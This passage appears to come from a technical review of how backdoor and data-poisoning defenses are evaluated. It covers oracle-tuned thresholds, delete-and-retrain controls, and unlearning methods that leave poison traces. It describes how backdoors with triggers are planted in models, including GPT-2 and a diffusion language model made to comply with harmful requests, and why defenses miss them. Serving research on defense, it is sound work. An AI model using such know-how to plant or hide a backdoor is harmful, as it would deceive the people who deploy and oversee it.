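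An evaluator who planted the poison knows the right value of $m$, but a real defender has to guess. In the running example with ten classes, the correct bound, $m = 500$, means deleting 750 images from every class, or 7,500 in total, at least 7,000 of them clean. A guess of 100 would delete only 150 from each class and leave at least 350 poisoned images, more than Tran and colleagues needed for a successful attack. A guess of 2,000 would delete 30,000 images, more than half the dataset. If the defender knows the target class as well as the correct bound, the defense can delete as few as 250 clean images. A paper might mention only in its setup that the defender knows $m$ and the target class, but this knowledge can spare thousands of clean images.

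In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach*, Spectral Signatures discarded 4.2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images against BadNets and 48.0% against WaNet. The number of images it removed must have differed greatly between the two tests, and Spectral Signatures has no step for estimating that number from the data. Even so, it found only 1.1% of the poison from Adap-Patch, an attack designed to prevent the separation that Spectral Signatures relies on.

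Abad and colleagues instead ran Spectral Signatures with its default settings, on CIFAR-100. Averaged over attacks and networks, the remaining ASR rose from 41.4% at a poison rate of 0.5% to 95.3% at 20%. Part of the rise is probably because more poison makes an attack stronger, but the remaining ASR would also rise if the number of samples removed did not grow with the amount of poison. The method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for instance, applies it to models of program code.

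### Thresholds chosen with the answers

A detector usually consists of a score and a rule for deciding which scores are suspicious. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach* describes the choice of rule $\xi$ as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\xi}\; \text{TPR}(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(\xi) \le \alpha.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples it flags, and $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable FPR. Calculating either rate requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so a real defender has to approximate the best threshold, for example by looking for clusters in the scores. An evaluator who tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the best TPR has used a sample oracle to set the threshold, even if the score uses no special knowledge.

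In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) openly used knowledge of the attacks to tune rival defenses. They compared their own defense, which searches for a small pattern that moves images from one class to another, with Spectral Signatures and two methods that cluster the network's representations, Activation Clustering and Cluster Impurity. For both clustering methods, they chose the thresholds that detected the most attacks without a false alarm on clean data. The best threshold for Activation Clustering was 0.52 on a wide network and 0.29 on a compact one, so a defender would have had to know how to adjust it.

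When Xiang and colleagues tested Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, they also told the defender that an attack existed and which class it targeted. They set Spectral Signatures to delete 1,000 images, nearly twice the number of poisoned ones, and noted that a practical defender could not easily choose this number.

Because the competitors received the help, their failures are more informative. Cluster Impurity detected none of the 18 attacks on the wide network, even with a threshold chosen in its favour. The competitors' successes are less informative, because the same methods might do worse without help. The help was also not ideal, since in the attacks with 500 poisoned images, deleting 1,000 images meant losing at least 500 clean ones, about a tenth of the clean images in the class, even if the ranking was perfect.

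*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gives Spectral Signatures similar help by specifying which class is poisoned, an assumption the paper acknowledges "does not hold in practice". That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defense deleted 135. For most pairs of classes, it removed none of the poisoned images. Since it failed even with this help, it would not have done better if it also had to find the poisoned class.

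### Settings chosen by attack success

Measuring the ASR requires the trigger. Researchers therefore use a trigger oracle if they try several learning rates, training lengths or pruning fractions and report the one that leaves the lowest ASR, or if they stop a defense when the ASR reaches its lowest point. A defender can monitor clean accuracy without the trigger. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), for example, stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%.

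Since extra information cannot hurt, choosing the best setting separately for each attack can never look worse than choosing one setting for all of them, and the difference can be large. In this invented example, a defense has three settings, all of which meet the accuracy requirement, and faces two equally likely attacks:

| Setting | ASR for attack A | ASR for attack B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
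| 1 | 5% | 70% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |

A paper that tunes the defense for each attack would report 5% and 10%, an average of 7.5%. A defender who cannot tell which attack is present can do no better than 27.5% with a single setting. The 20-point difference comes from knowing the attack, though the paper's table would make it appear to come from the defense.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, found that most of the algorithms it tested depend strongly on a few settings. One defense, NAD, uses distillation, which retrains the suspect model to imitate a teacher model. Too much weight on distillation severely reduced clean accuracy, and too little left the ASR high for an attack that blends a faint image into each input. The defender can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR, so tuning by clean accuracy alone would favour too little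 distillation.

The defense in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* has a setting whose best value depends on the strength of the attack. Since a defender may not know the strength, the method trains several trigger models with different values and combines them, so the defender doesn't have to choose one value.

### Detectors trained or designed for the attack

A defender can also receive knowledge as training examples, in the form of models with known backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes a defense trained this way. One team trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors with patch triggers, using up to 20 poisoned examples from each model. On a separate set of models, the attacks worked on 7% of triggered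 inputs after this defense, compared with 24% after simple weight pruning.

Pruning weights needs no poisoned examples, so some of the advantage may come from what the defense had learned about patches. Reese and colleagues ask how realistic it is to rely on such examples, since attackers usually do not reveal their triggers or methods.

The same defense used 300 reference images that were supposed to be clean. In another test, replacing five of them with poisoned images when the defense was in use raised the ASR from 17.8% to 25.7%. A trusted clean set therefore belongs on the list of what the defender knows, because it guarantees that certain samples are not poisoned.

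Training a detector on known attacks is less of a problem if it also works on others. *Odyssey* (2020) tested its detector of backdoored models on unseen triggers, and accuracy was only 2% lower than on known ones. The detector did worst on models trained to resist small input changes, which suggests that a test of generalisation needs to vary more than the trigger.

Even a defense that uses no training examples may be designed around assumptions about the attack. STRIP overlays an input with other images and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, because it assumes that a trigger forces one target label whatever else is in the picture. Veldanda and Garg set it to reject 3% of clean inputs. It then let through 10.3% of triggered inputs in an attack that used a pair of sunglasses as the trigger and had one target label. It let through 99.2% in an attack that made the model read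 each digit as the next one up, so that the target depended on the input.

STRIP can legitimately assume that an attack has one target. But an evaluator who tests it only on such attacks ensures that the assumption is true, and so in effect gives the defender a correct description of the attack.

### How common these practices are

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defense papers from nine leading AI and security conferences, the broadest check on such assumptions so far. For each paper, they recorded whether the defender knows that a backdoor exists, what the trigger is, its properties (such as size and location) and its distribution, and whether the attack has a specific target. They also recorded what the defender knows about the model, what data and extra models are available, and what the defender can change. These fields cover most of the table above, but it is hard to tell from stated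 assumptions whether someone chose a threshold by looking at the results.

Among defenses that act before training, poisoned data was the second most used resource, after extra models. Abad and colleagues object that relying on poisoned data would work generally only if the defender had examples of every potential attack. Few of the defenses act before training; nearly 60% act after it and 33% during it.

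About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and tries to get around it. The share was around 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. In the other papers, the attacks do not respond to the defense, so the defense's assumptions about the attacks are more likely to hold than they would against an adaptive attacker.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on three image datasets with five attacks. They report that most defenses came with settings found by experiment and no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation, so they used the defaults in each defense's published code. With these defaults, the remaining ASR varied widely across datasets for most defenses, and only three were close to consistent. On ImageNet, two of those three reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing and the third failed completely.

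These results probably understate what some of the defenses can do, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge, because a competent defender would adapt the settings to a new dataset. But default settings may also reflect undisclosed knowledge of the attack and dataset. Over 73% of the surveyed defenses used the small datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, and BadNets was one of the two most common attacks. If a defense's developers tuned its defaults against BadNets on CIFAR-10, then testing those defaults on the same attack and dataset doesn't show how the defense handles an unknown attack.

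### What to disclose, and how to test for hidden knowledge

For each defender in a comparison, including the rivals and the version with no help, an evaluation should state:

- which facts about the attack the defender receives, and which it estimates from the data;
- how the evaluator chose every count, threshold, training length and stopping point, and on which data;
- whether anyone saw the ASR or the true list of poisoned samples before fixing those choices;
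- how much trusted clean data the defender has, and why it is trustworthy;
- which attacks supplied any poisoned examples or backdoored models used to build the defense;
- what the attacker knows about the defense;
- what the defense does to a dataset or model with no backdoor.

Researchers can disclose only the knowledge they notice they have given the defender. A more reliable check is to fix every setting before choosing the attack, and then run the evaluation again. One person can choose the settings using clean data and a set of development attacks, while another picks test attacks from different families and sometimes supplies no attack. The settings can still depend on anything the defender can observe, such as clean accuracy, as long as the rule for adjusting them is fixed in advance.

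If the ASR is much higher in the second run, the original result depended on knowledge of the attack. In the example with three settings, the average would rise from 7.5% to at least 27.5%. The size of the rise also depends on how well the development attacks represent the test attacks, so it only roughly estimates how much the hidden knowledge lowered the ASR.

A smaller rise could be due to chance, since the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses when Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times. Each defense also needs the same tuning effort. Otherwise, one may score better because its developers spent longer tuning it on the development attacks.

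*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) comes close to testing how much a defender gains from knowing the attack. It evaluated defenses against a new attack using settings that earlier researchers had optimised for a BadNets patch. Retuning two of the defenses, fine-tuning and fine-pruning, brought no significant improvement, so knowing the new attack helped little with these two. It changed only the pruning rate, which it lowered because the original rate reduced clean accuracy by more than the permitted 2%. A real defender could have noticed the drop in accuracy and lowered the rate without knowing anything about the attack.

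## Deleting every poisoned sample and retraining

The most direct way to use a correct list of poisoned samples is to delete them all and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Any remaining attack success rate (ASR) must then come from something other than the listed samples. Researchers in machine unlearning use the same kind of retrained model as the target for methods that try to avoid retraining.

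### The procedure

A standard test of this response has six steps:

1. Poison a clean dataset. Keep the list of poisoned samples, and the originals of any samples the attack altered.
2. Train a model on the poisoned dataset with no defense, and measure its ASR and clean accuracy.
3. Delete exactly the listed samples.
4. Train a new model on the remaining data, from fresh random weights and with the same recipe (architecture, training length, learning-rate schedule and so on).
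5. Measure ASR and clean accuracy on the same test inputs as before.
6. Repeat with several random seeds, and report the average and the spread.

Step 2 checks that there is a backdoor to remove. CorruptEncoder, one of the attacks in the *TraceGuard* experiments, had an ASR of 0.02% with no defense, so a low ASR after filtering is no evidence that the filter works against it.

The training recipe has to stay the same because small changes to it can matter as much as the deletion. Most attacks in BackdoorBench train with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that shrinks during training, but the settings for WaNet and two other attacks keep it constant. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) changed only this setting for WaNet, and the accuracy of an almost unpoisoned model rose from 91.50% to 94.18%. An evaluator who trained the poisoned model with a constant rate and the new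 model with a shrinking one would wrongly credit deletion with about 2.7 points of accuracy.

*Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses nearly the same procedure to compare real filters. Two of the defenses it tests, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation, normally follow detection with an unlearning step, which the paper replaces with deletion and retraining. The results therefore depend more on which samples each method flags and less on what it does with them. The paper suggests that future work hold detection quality constant and compare what defenses do with the flagged samples.

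The ASR can vary considerably between runs, so a single run can be misleading. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports ten filterings that each left 54 poisoned recordings in the training set, with a standard deviation in ASR of 5.8 percentage points. With that much variation, an average over three runs would still have a standard error of about 3.3 points. Results after perfect deletion may vary less, since a few dozen leftover samples can be just enough to make an attack work in some runs and not others. Xu and colleagues repeat the poisoning as well as the training, so their spread also includes variation from which samples the attacker picked.

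### Two controls

The more important control is a model trained with the same recipe on the original clean data. Without this baseline, an evaluator could mistake ordinary errors for a surviving backdoor.

The control data must contain no poison. BackdoorBench does not accept a poison rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues normally used controls with ten poisoned images among 50,000. For an attack that blends a faint image into each input, those ten images produced an ASR of 11% to 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for a model trained without poison. Using the contaminated model as the baseline would have hidden a gap in ASR of about ten percentage points, so Xu and colleagues rejected it as a control for that attack.

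The other control is a model retrained after deleting the same number of samples at random from the poisoned dataset. In the running example, deleting 500 of the 50,000 images at random removes about five of the 500 poisoned ones, so the ASR should stay near 98%. If it falls sharply, the backdoor was fragile and almost any retraining might have broken it. In the *TraceGuard* experiments on BadCLIP++, an attack on models that learn from images paired with text, the ASR was above 87% after random deletion and 4.2% after deleting the same number of examples chosen by TraceGuard.

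Random deletion also helps explain changes in clean performance. Against another attack, TraceGuard raised clean performance from 39.5% to 50.3%, while random deletion left it at 39.8%. The improvement therefore came from which examples TraceGuard deleted, not from retraining on a smaller dataset.

More often deletion lowers accuracy, and real filters tend to delete far more than the poison. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) deletes the most suspicious 10% of a large collection of captioned images before retraining, although deleting 1% was enough to stop a patch trigger. Alex and colleagues' defense, BaDLoss, deletes 40% of the training set, but poison made up only about 8% of the set in their main CIFAR-10 experiment, which combined seven attacks.

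As the deleted share rose from 10% to 40%, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.4%. Without a random control, we can't tell how much of this fall came from having less data and how much from losing particularly useful images. BaDLoss also deletes unevenly across classes. On a set of traffic signs, it removed 52.5% of the clean images in the smallest tenth of classes and 25.5% in the largest tenth. A second random control, which deletes as many images from each class as the filter did, would account for this imbalance.

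### Inserted and altered samples

What deletion leaves behind depends on how the attacker added the poison. Let $D$ be the original clean dataset and $P$ the poisoned samples. If the attacker inserts new samples, as Gu and colleagues did with their copied stop signs, deletion recovers the original dataset exactly:

$$(D \cup P) \setminus P = D.$$

The retrained model and the clean control then have the same training data, and any difference between them is due to chance.

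If the attacker alters existing samples, as in the formal definition in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, the poison replaces a set of originals $O$. Deletion cannot bring these back:

$$\big((D \setminus O) \cup P\big) \setminus P = D \setminus O.$$

The response gap now includes the effect of losing the clean originals. How much this matters depends on which classes they came from.

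Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 5,000 images each, and a clean-label attack alters 500 images in the target class. Deleting them removes 1% of the dataset but 10% of the target class. If a dirty-label attack instead took 500 images evenly from the other nine classes, deleting them would remove about 56 images, or 1.1%, from each of those classes.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested a clean-label attack that alters much more of its target class, half of it on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 training images. On Tiny-ImageNet, their filter HARVEY caught 99% of the altered images, which left about five examples of the target class. The ASR was 0.00%, but a network trained on five images of a class will hardly ever predict that class, with or without a trigger. Overall accuracy barely changed (57.37%, against 57.43% with no defense) because the class makes up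 only 0.5% of the test set.

On CIFAR-10, HARVEY deleted nearly all of the 2,500 altered images and some clean ones, and overall accuracy fell by 0.73 points. If the whole drop was in the target class, accuracy on that class fell by about 7 points. An evaluation of a clean-label attack should therefore report the target class's accuracy separately.

Attacks that change only labels can take most of their images from the source class, the class whose triggered images the attacker wants misclassified. In the dog-and-cat version of FLIP that Dey and Islam tested, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels were on pictures of dogs. Deleting all 1,500 images would remove 28% of the dogs in the training set. The retrained model would probably mistake more dogs for cats, which would raise the ASR even though no poison remained. Deleting the poisoned samples of a clean-label attack would likely lower the ASR,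 because a model trained on fewer target-class images tends to predict that class less often.

An evaluator who has kept the originals can measure this effect by training one model on $D$ and another on $D \setminus O$. Any difference between the two models, apart from chance, is due to the missing originals.

### Why some ASR can remain

Deleting every poisoned sample and retraining often removes nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The filter in *IBD-PSC* (2024) found every poisoned sample with almost no false alarms, and after retraining on CIFAR-10 the attack success rate (ASR) was below 0.5% for each of three attacks. If the ASR remains higher than this, an evaluator has to work out why.

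Ordinary errors always contribute. If a classifier with $K$ classes and clean accuracy $\text{CA}$ spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong classes, and the trigger has no effect, its ASR will be about

$$\frac{1 - \text{CA}}{K - 1}.$$

Zhao and Wressnegger's results for the patch attack fit this fairly well. HARVEY detected all 5,000 poisoned images with both networks they tried on CIFAR-10. After retraining, the larger network had 93.34% accuracy, for which the formula gives an ASR of 0.74%, and they measured 0.56%. The smaller network had 89.52% accuracy, for which the formula gives 1.16%, and they measured 1.50%. The smaller network's higher ASR therefore doesn't show that it kept more of the backdoor.

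The formula fails when some classes are easy to confuse. For the clean network that Dey and Islam trained, it gives 0.8%, far below the 6.1% baseline for dogs and cats.

A language model may already show the target behaviour without a backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a backdoor that makes LLaDA-8B comply with harmful requests. The poisoned model complied with 89% of requests that contained the trigger and with 18% of the same requests without it. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's ordinary compliance. If so, deleting every poisoned sample and retraining would probably still leave an ASR of around 18%.

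A trigger that resembles features of the target class can also mislead a model that has never seen poison. This may explain why one attack in Alex and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments succeeded more often with most defenses than with none. The sinusoid attack adds faint stripes to 500 images of one class and leaves the labels correct. Its success rate was 18.9% with no defense and higher, at up to 45.3%, with seven of the nine defenses. The other two lowered it but also cut clean accuracy to 21% and 61%.

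Random variation between runs could be responsible, but Alex and colleagues also doubled the strength of the stripes at test time, and strong stripes might push almost any model towards that class. Testing a clean model on the same striped images would help to decide between these explanations, but their tables do not include this test. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with SIG, which also uses stripes. Their control models for SIG were trained with at most ten poisoned images but still exceeded the 5% ASR limit they had set for a valid control.

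The backdoor can also come from the starting weights. Few developers train large models from scratch, and someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model could delete every poisoned sample from their own data and still keep a backdoor like the one Kurita and colleagues planted. A clean control that starts from the same weights will then have a high ASR too, so the problem will show up only in a comparison with a model trained from fresh or trusted weights.

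Four measurements can separate these causes. The table shows the pattern each cause would produce alone, using invented numbers for a retrained model with an ASR of 12%. Each column gives the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. The clean data in the last two columns includes all the originals.

| Cause | Retrained model, with trigger | Retrained model, no trigger | Clean data, same starting weights, with trigger | Clean data, fresh weights, with trigger |
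|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Lost originals | 12% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Trigger resembles the target class | 12% | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Backdoor in the starting weights | 12% | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| Poison missing from the list | 12% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In practice, a result will often have several causes. The list of poisoned samples can be incomplete if, for example, the dataset already contained another attacker's samples before the evaluator added their own.

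### Perfect deletion beside real filters

*TraceGuard* compares real filters with an oracle that knows which examples are poisoned and deletes as many examples as TraceGuard does. The table gives the ASR after retraining for five attacks on image-text data, with one training run per entry. The two weaker filters are simplified versions of TraceGuard. One always deletes 5% of the data, and the other ranks examples by the average of six suspicion scores.

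| Deletion | Text-Guided Backdoor | Concept-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP++ | MP-Nav | PoisonedEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.14% | 68.30% | 91.40% | 94.33% | 100.00% |
| Fixed 5% | 58.86% | 68.51% | 84.60% | 74.33% | 100.00% |
| Average of six scores | 23.89% | 40.36% | 90.00% | 80.50% | 100.00% |
| TraceGuard | 0.91% | 0.00% | 3.20% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Oracle, same number deleted | 1.67% | 0.00% | 4.20% | 0.33% | 0.00% |

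TraceGuard and the oracle should rank equal on all five attacks, although TraceGuard scored better on two and worse on one. TraceGuard found all of the poison in every case, so neither method left any in the training data. Their scores can differ only because of the clean examples TraceGuard deleted and the randomness of training. In the Concept-Guided case, TraceGuard deleted no clean examples, so both methods trained on the same data, and their scores match. For BadCLIP++, three TraceGuard runs had a standard deviation of 1.91 points, so a one-point lead over the oracle is within the noise.

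Most of TraceGuard's loss in clean accuracy on MP-Nav seems to come from deleting the poisoned examples, which must have helped with the ordinary task, and not from TraceGuard's mistakes. Clean accuracy was 88.33% with no deletion, 86.00% with the fixed 5% filter and 74.17% with TraceGuard. The oracle, which makes no mistakes about which examples are poisoned, had an even lower accuracy of 71.17%.

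Against ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard found 91% of the poison, but deleting only those samples left an ASR of 78.98%. Oracle deletion of all the poison left 1.55%. Nearly all of the remaining attack success is therefore due to the poison that TraceGuard missed. Better detection could fix this, as could a different response to the samples already detected.

Dey and Islam use a model trained on the correct labels as their reference. It keeps all 50,000 images, so it is a clean control rather than a perfect filter. One of their filters is SPECTRE, a relative of Spectral Signatures that uses statistics less easily distorted by outliers. The other is their own audit, which compares each image with the average image of every class, using features from a public model that never saw the training labels. They average the ASR and accuracy for both filters over three runs.

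| Training data | Deleted | ASR, truck to deer | Accuracy | Deleted | ASR, dog to cat | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no filter | 0 | 99.73% | 89.47% | 0 | 94.67% | 89.33% |
| After SPECTRE | 10,000 | 0.97% | 90.94% | 10,000 | 51.30% | 89.12% |
| After their audit | 2,981 | 0.20% | 92.23% | 2,728 | 24.30% | 91.88% |
| Correct labels | 0 | 0.1% | 92.57% | 0 | 6.1% | 92.57% |

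For trucks and deer, the audit and SPECTRE both bring the ASR within a percentage point of the reference, so accuracy is the better reason to prefer the audit. The retrained model is 0.3 points less accurate than the clean model after the audit and 1.6 points less accurate after SPECTRE. For dogs and cats, the ASR remains 18 points above the baseline after the audit and 45 points above it after SPECTRE.

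Subtracting the same baseline from every filter's ASR can't change how the filters rank on a given attack, but it can change whether a filter passes or fails. On the dog-and-cat task, even the clean model would fail a fixed limit of 5%.

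## Removing known poison from a trained model without retraining

Deleting the poison and retraining usually removes a backdoor, but it takes about as much compute as the original training. This hardly matters on small benchmarks. In the experiments of *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), retraining a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 took about three minutes. Retraining a large model can take too much compute to be practical, so a defender with a complete list of the poison may prefer to repair the existing model.

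Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if certain samples had never been in its training data, using far less computation than retraining. Much of the research concerns privacy, because laws can require a company to delete someone's data on request. Researchers call the samples to be removed the "forget set" and the rest the "retain set". For a defender with a perfect list of the poison, the forget set contains all the poisoned samples and no clean ones.

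### How the methods work

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods:

- Continued training takes more training steps on the retain set, in the hope that the network gradually loses what it no longer sees.
- Noisy continued training does the same but adds random noise to each step.
- Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss on the poison, to reverse what the network learned from it.
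- NegGrad+ combines the two, lowering the loss on the retain set while raising it on the poison.
- Resetting the last layers gives them fresh random weights and trains them on the retain set, with the earlier layers frozen.
- Continued training of the last layers also freezes the earlier ones, but starts from the existing weights.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the poison.
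- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the poison than for the training data as a whole.

Unlearning methods vary widely in how much computation they need. In poisoning tests on CIFAR-10, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that SSD used 6% as much computation as retraining and SCRUB used about 27%.

Gradient ascent also needs a stopping rule, because the loss on the poison can keep rising long after the model has become useless. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which studies models that summarise text, allows at most 50 steps. Every ten steps it checks summary quality on 500 clean examples, and it returns to the previous saved model if quality has dropped below 95% of its original level.

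### Eight methods with a complete list

Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data. They gave each method every poisoned sample and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. They had trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), so each method could use up to ten more. They had fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 25,000 film reviews for ten epochs, so the limit there was one more epoch.

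They used four kinds of poisoning:

- Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs. The attacker picks a bad set of weights and alters training images until training settles near those weights.
- Targeted poisoning makes the network misclassify one chosen test image, which the attacker does not alter. The attacker makes small changes to 750 training images and leaves their labels correct.
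- The backdoor attack uses the word "Disney" as a trigger. The attacker changes the answers for training reviews that contain it, of which there are 355.
- Gaussian poisoning adds random noise to training samples. It has no noticeable effect on the model's performance and serves only to measure what unlearning leaves behind.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after indiscriminate poisoning and ten epochs of unlearning. SSD is not among the methods reported for this attack.

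| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no unlearning | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Continued training | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| Continued training of last layers | 71.20% | 63.80% |
| Resetting last layers | 49.90% | 43.26% |
| Noisy continued training, NegGrad+, gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% |

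Continued training recovered 80% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images and 87% with 1,250. SCRUB recovered 50% and 74% respectively, so Pawelczyk and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it "completely fails" against this attack. The two methods that train only the last layers made the model worse than it was without unlearning, and the three methods in the 10% row left it no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes.

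Against targeted poisoning, no method matched retraining. Continued training preserved accuracy but usually left the attack working. Gradient ascent weakened the attack on the image network but lowered accuracy by far more than ten percentage points. These results are based on fewer cases than the others, because the attack had worked on only about 30 of the 100 targeted test images.

None of the six methods tested in the study removed the Disney backdoor from GPT-2. Resetting the last three layers reduced accuracy to zero, probably because it destroyed the model's ability to generate text. The study included no other attack with a trigger, such as an image backdoor like Gu's yellow square.

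### Measuring what remains with random noise

A common way to check unlearning is a membership inference test, which predicts whether a sample was in the training data. The standard version predicts that it was if the model's loss on the sample is below a threshold. By this test, most of the eight methods appeared to have removed the poison.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a more sensitive test around their Gaussian poison. For a clean sample $x$ with label $y$, the poisoned version is

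$$x' = x + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \varepsilon^2 I),$$

where $\xi$ is random noise that the evaluator records. After unlearning, the evaluator computes the gradient $g = \nabla_x\, \ell(\theta; x, y)$, the direction in which changing the clean input would raise the loss fastest, and compares it with the noise:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert}.$$

If the model was not trained on the noise, $g$ does not depend on $\xi$, and $I$ follows a standard normal distribution. If the model was trained on $x'$, training lowered the loss there, so the loss tends to fall from $x$ to $x'$ and $I$ is negative on average.

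In one test with 750 poisoned images, the mean of $I$ was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy continued training. For fresh noise it was 0.013. The standard error of the mean is about 0.037, so the value after training is still more than six standard errors from zero. Roughly two thirds of the original dependence on the noise remained.

The next table shows the test's detection rate for individual poisoned images when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of fresh noise. For a model with no trace of the poison, the detection rate is also 1%.

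| Model | Poisoned images detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Continued training of last layers | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Resetting last layers | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy continued training | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retrained without the poison | 1% | 89.9% |

Before unlearning the rate was 2.8%, so continued training on clean data removed nothing that the test could measure.

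The standard membership test missed this because, even before unlearning, it detected only about 1% of the poisoned images at the same 1% false alarm rate. A network can have a low loss on images it has never seen, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. Stronger membership tests can require training hundreds of additional models, while the Gaussian test needs one poisoned training run and about half a minute of computation.

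The Gaussian noise is harmless, though, so a trace of it does not measure attack success rate (ASR). A defender who cares only about the trigger could accept such a trace, but one who must honour a request to delete private data might not. Traces of clean data can also survive unlearning. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned models recognise slightly altered copies of forgotten clean samples more often than retrained models do.

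### Why the methods failed

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poison moves the weights further than ordinary data does, so undoing the change takes more steps than the compute budget allows. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on ResNet-18 features, with and without 384 poisoned samples. Removing the poisoned samples moved the weights much further than removing 384 random clean samples.

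If this explanation is right, more compute should help, and for indiscriminate poisoning it did. Increasing continued training from two epochs to ten raised accuracy from 83.67% to 87.71% and shrank the gap to the retrained model from 3.4 points to 1.5. But extra training made little difference for Gaussian poison when the last layers of the network were reset. The detection rate was 2.5% after six epochs and 2.6% after ten. Random noise with almost no effect on performance also seems unlikely to move the weights very far, yet its traces survived too.

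The other explanation is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data cannot correct. For linear regression with weights $\theta$ and $n$ clean samples, the gradient of the squared loss is

$$\frac{2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\theta \cdot x_i - y_i\right) x_i.$$

Suppose poison has added a vector $v$ to the weights, with $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every clean input. Then $v$ changes none of the terms in the sum, so training on clean data never removes it. It also doesn't affect any prediction on the clean inputs.

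For example, if a corner pixel is black (zero) in every clean image, clean images give no information about the weight on that pixel. An attacker can use this weight as a backdoor by making the pixel white. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, would eventually remove the backdoor. But ten epochs would shrink the weight by only about 2% with the settings Pawelczyk and colleagues used for continued training, assuming batches of 128 images.

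One test of this idea used 10,000 artificial samples with 1,000 features, of which only 50 carried much information. After indiscriminate poisoning, the clean-data gradient was nearly at right angles to the direction needed to undo the damage. The gradient was better aligned when the samples to forget were ordinary clean ones, even though there were enough of these to move the weights as far as the poison had.

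This explanation fits backdoors well, since a backdoor hardly affects clean inputs, but it fits the image experiments on indiscriminate poisoning less well. In those experiments, continued training on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy. An attack that lowers accuracy on ordinary images must move the weights in some direction that changes the model's outputs on those images. The explanation also suggests that methods that use the poison should do better, but gradient ascent and NegGrad+ mostly damaged the model.

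*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason for this damage: the forget set and the retain set usually have something in common, so raising the loss on the forget set also hurts performance on the retain set. In logistic regression, the paper shows that methods combining ascent and descent can produce a model further from the retrained model than the original was. All three image attacks in the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues keep the original labels, so raising the loss on a slightly altered image of a truck labeled "truck" may teach the network to misclassify trucks in general.

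No one has tested any of these explanations directly on the large networks where unlearning would be most useful. Each probably explains some of the failures.

### What the complete list rules out

Every method had the correct list, so a better detector could not have improved any of these results. Apart from chance, any difference between an unlearned model and the retrained one is a response gap. Retraining with the list worked, so the list was sufficient, but the defender lacked a good way to use it within 10% of the training compute.

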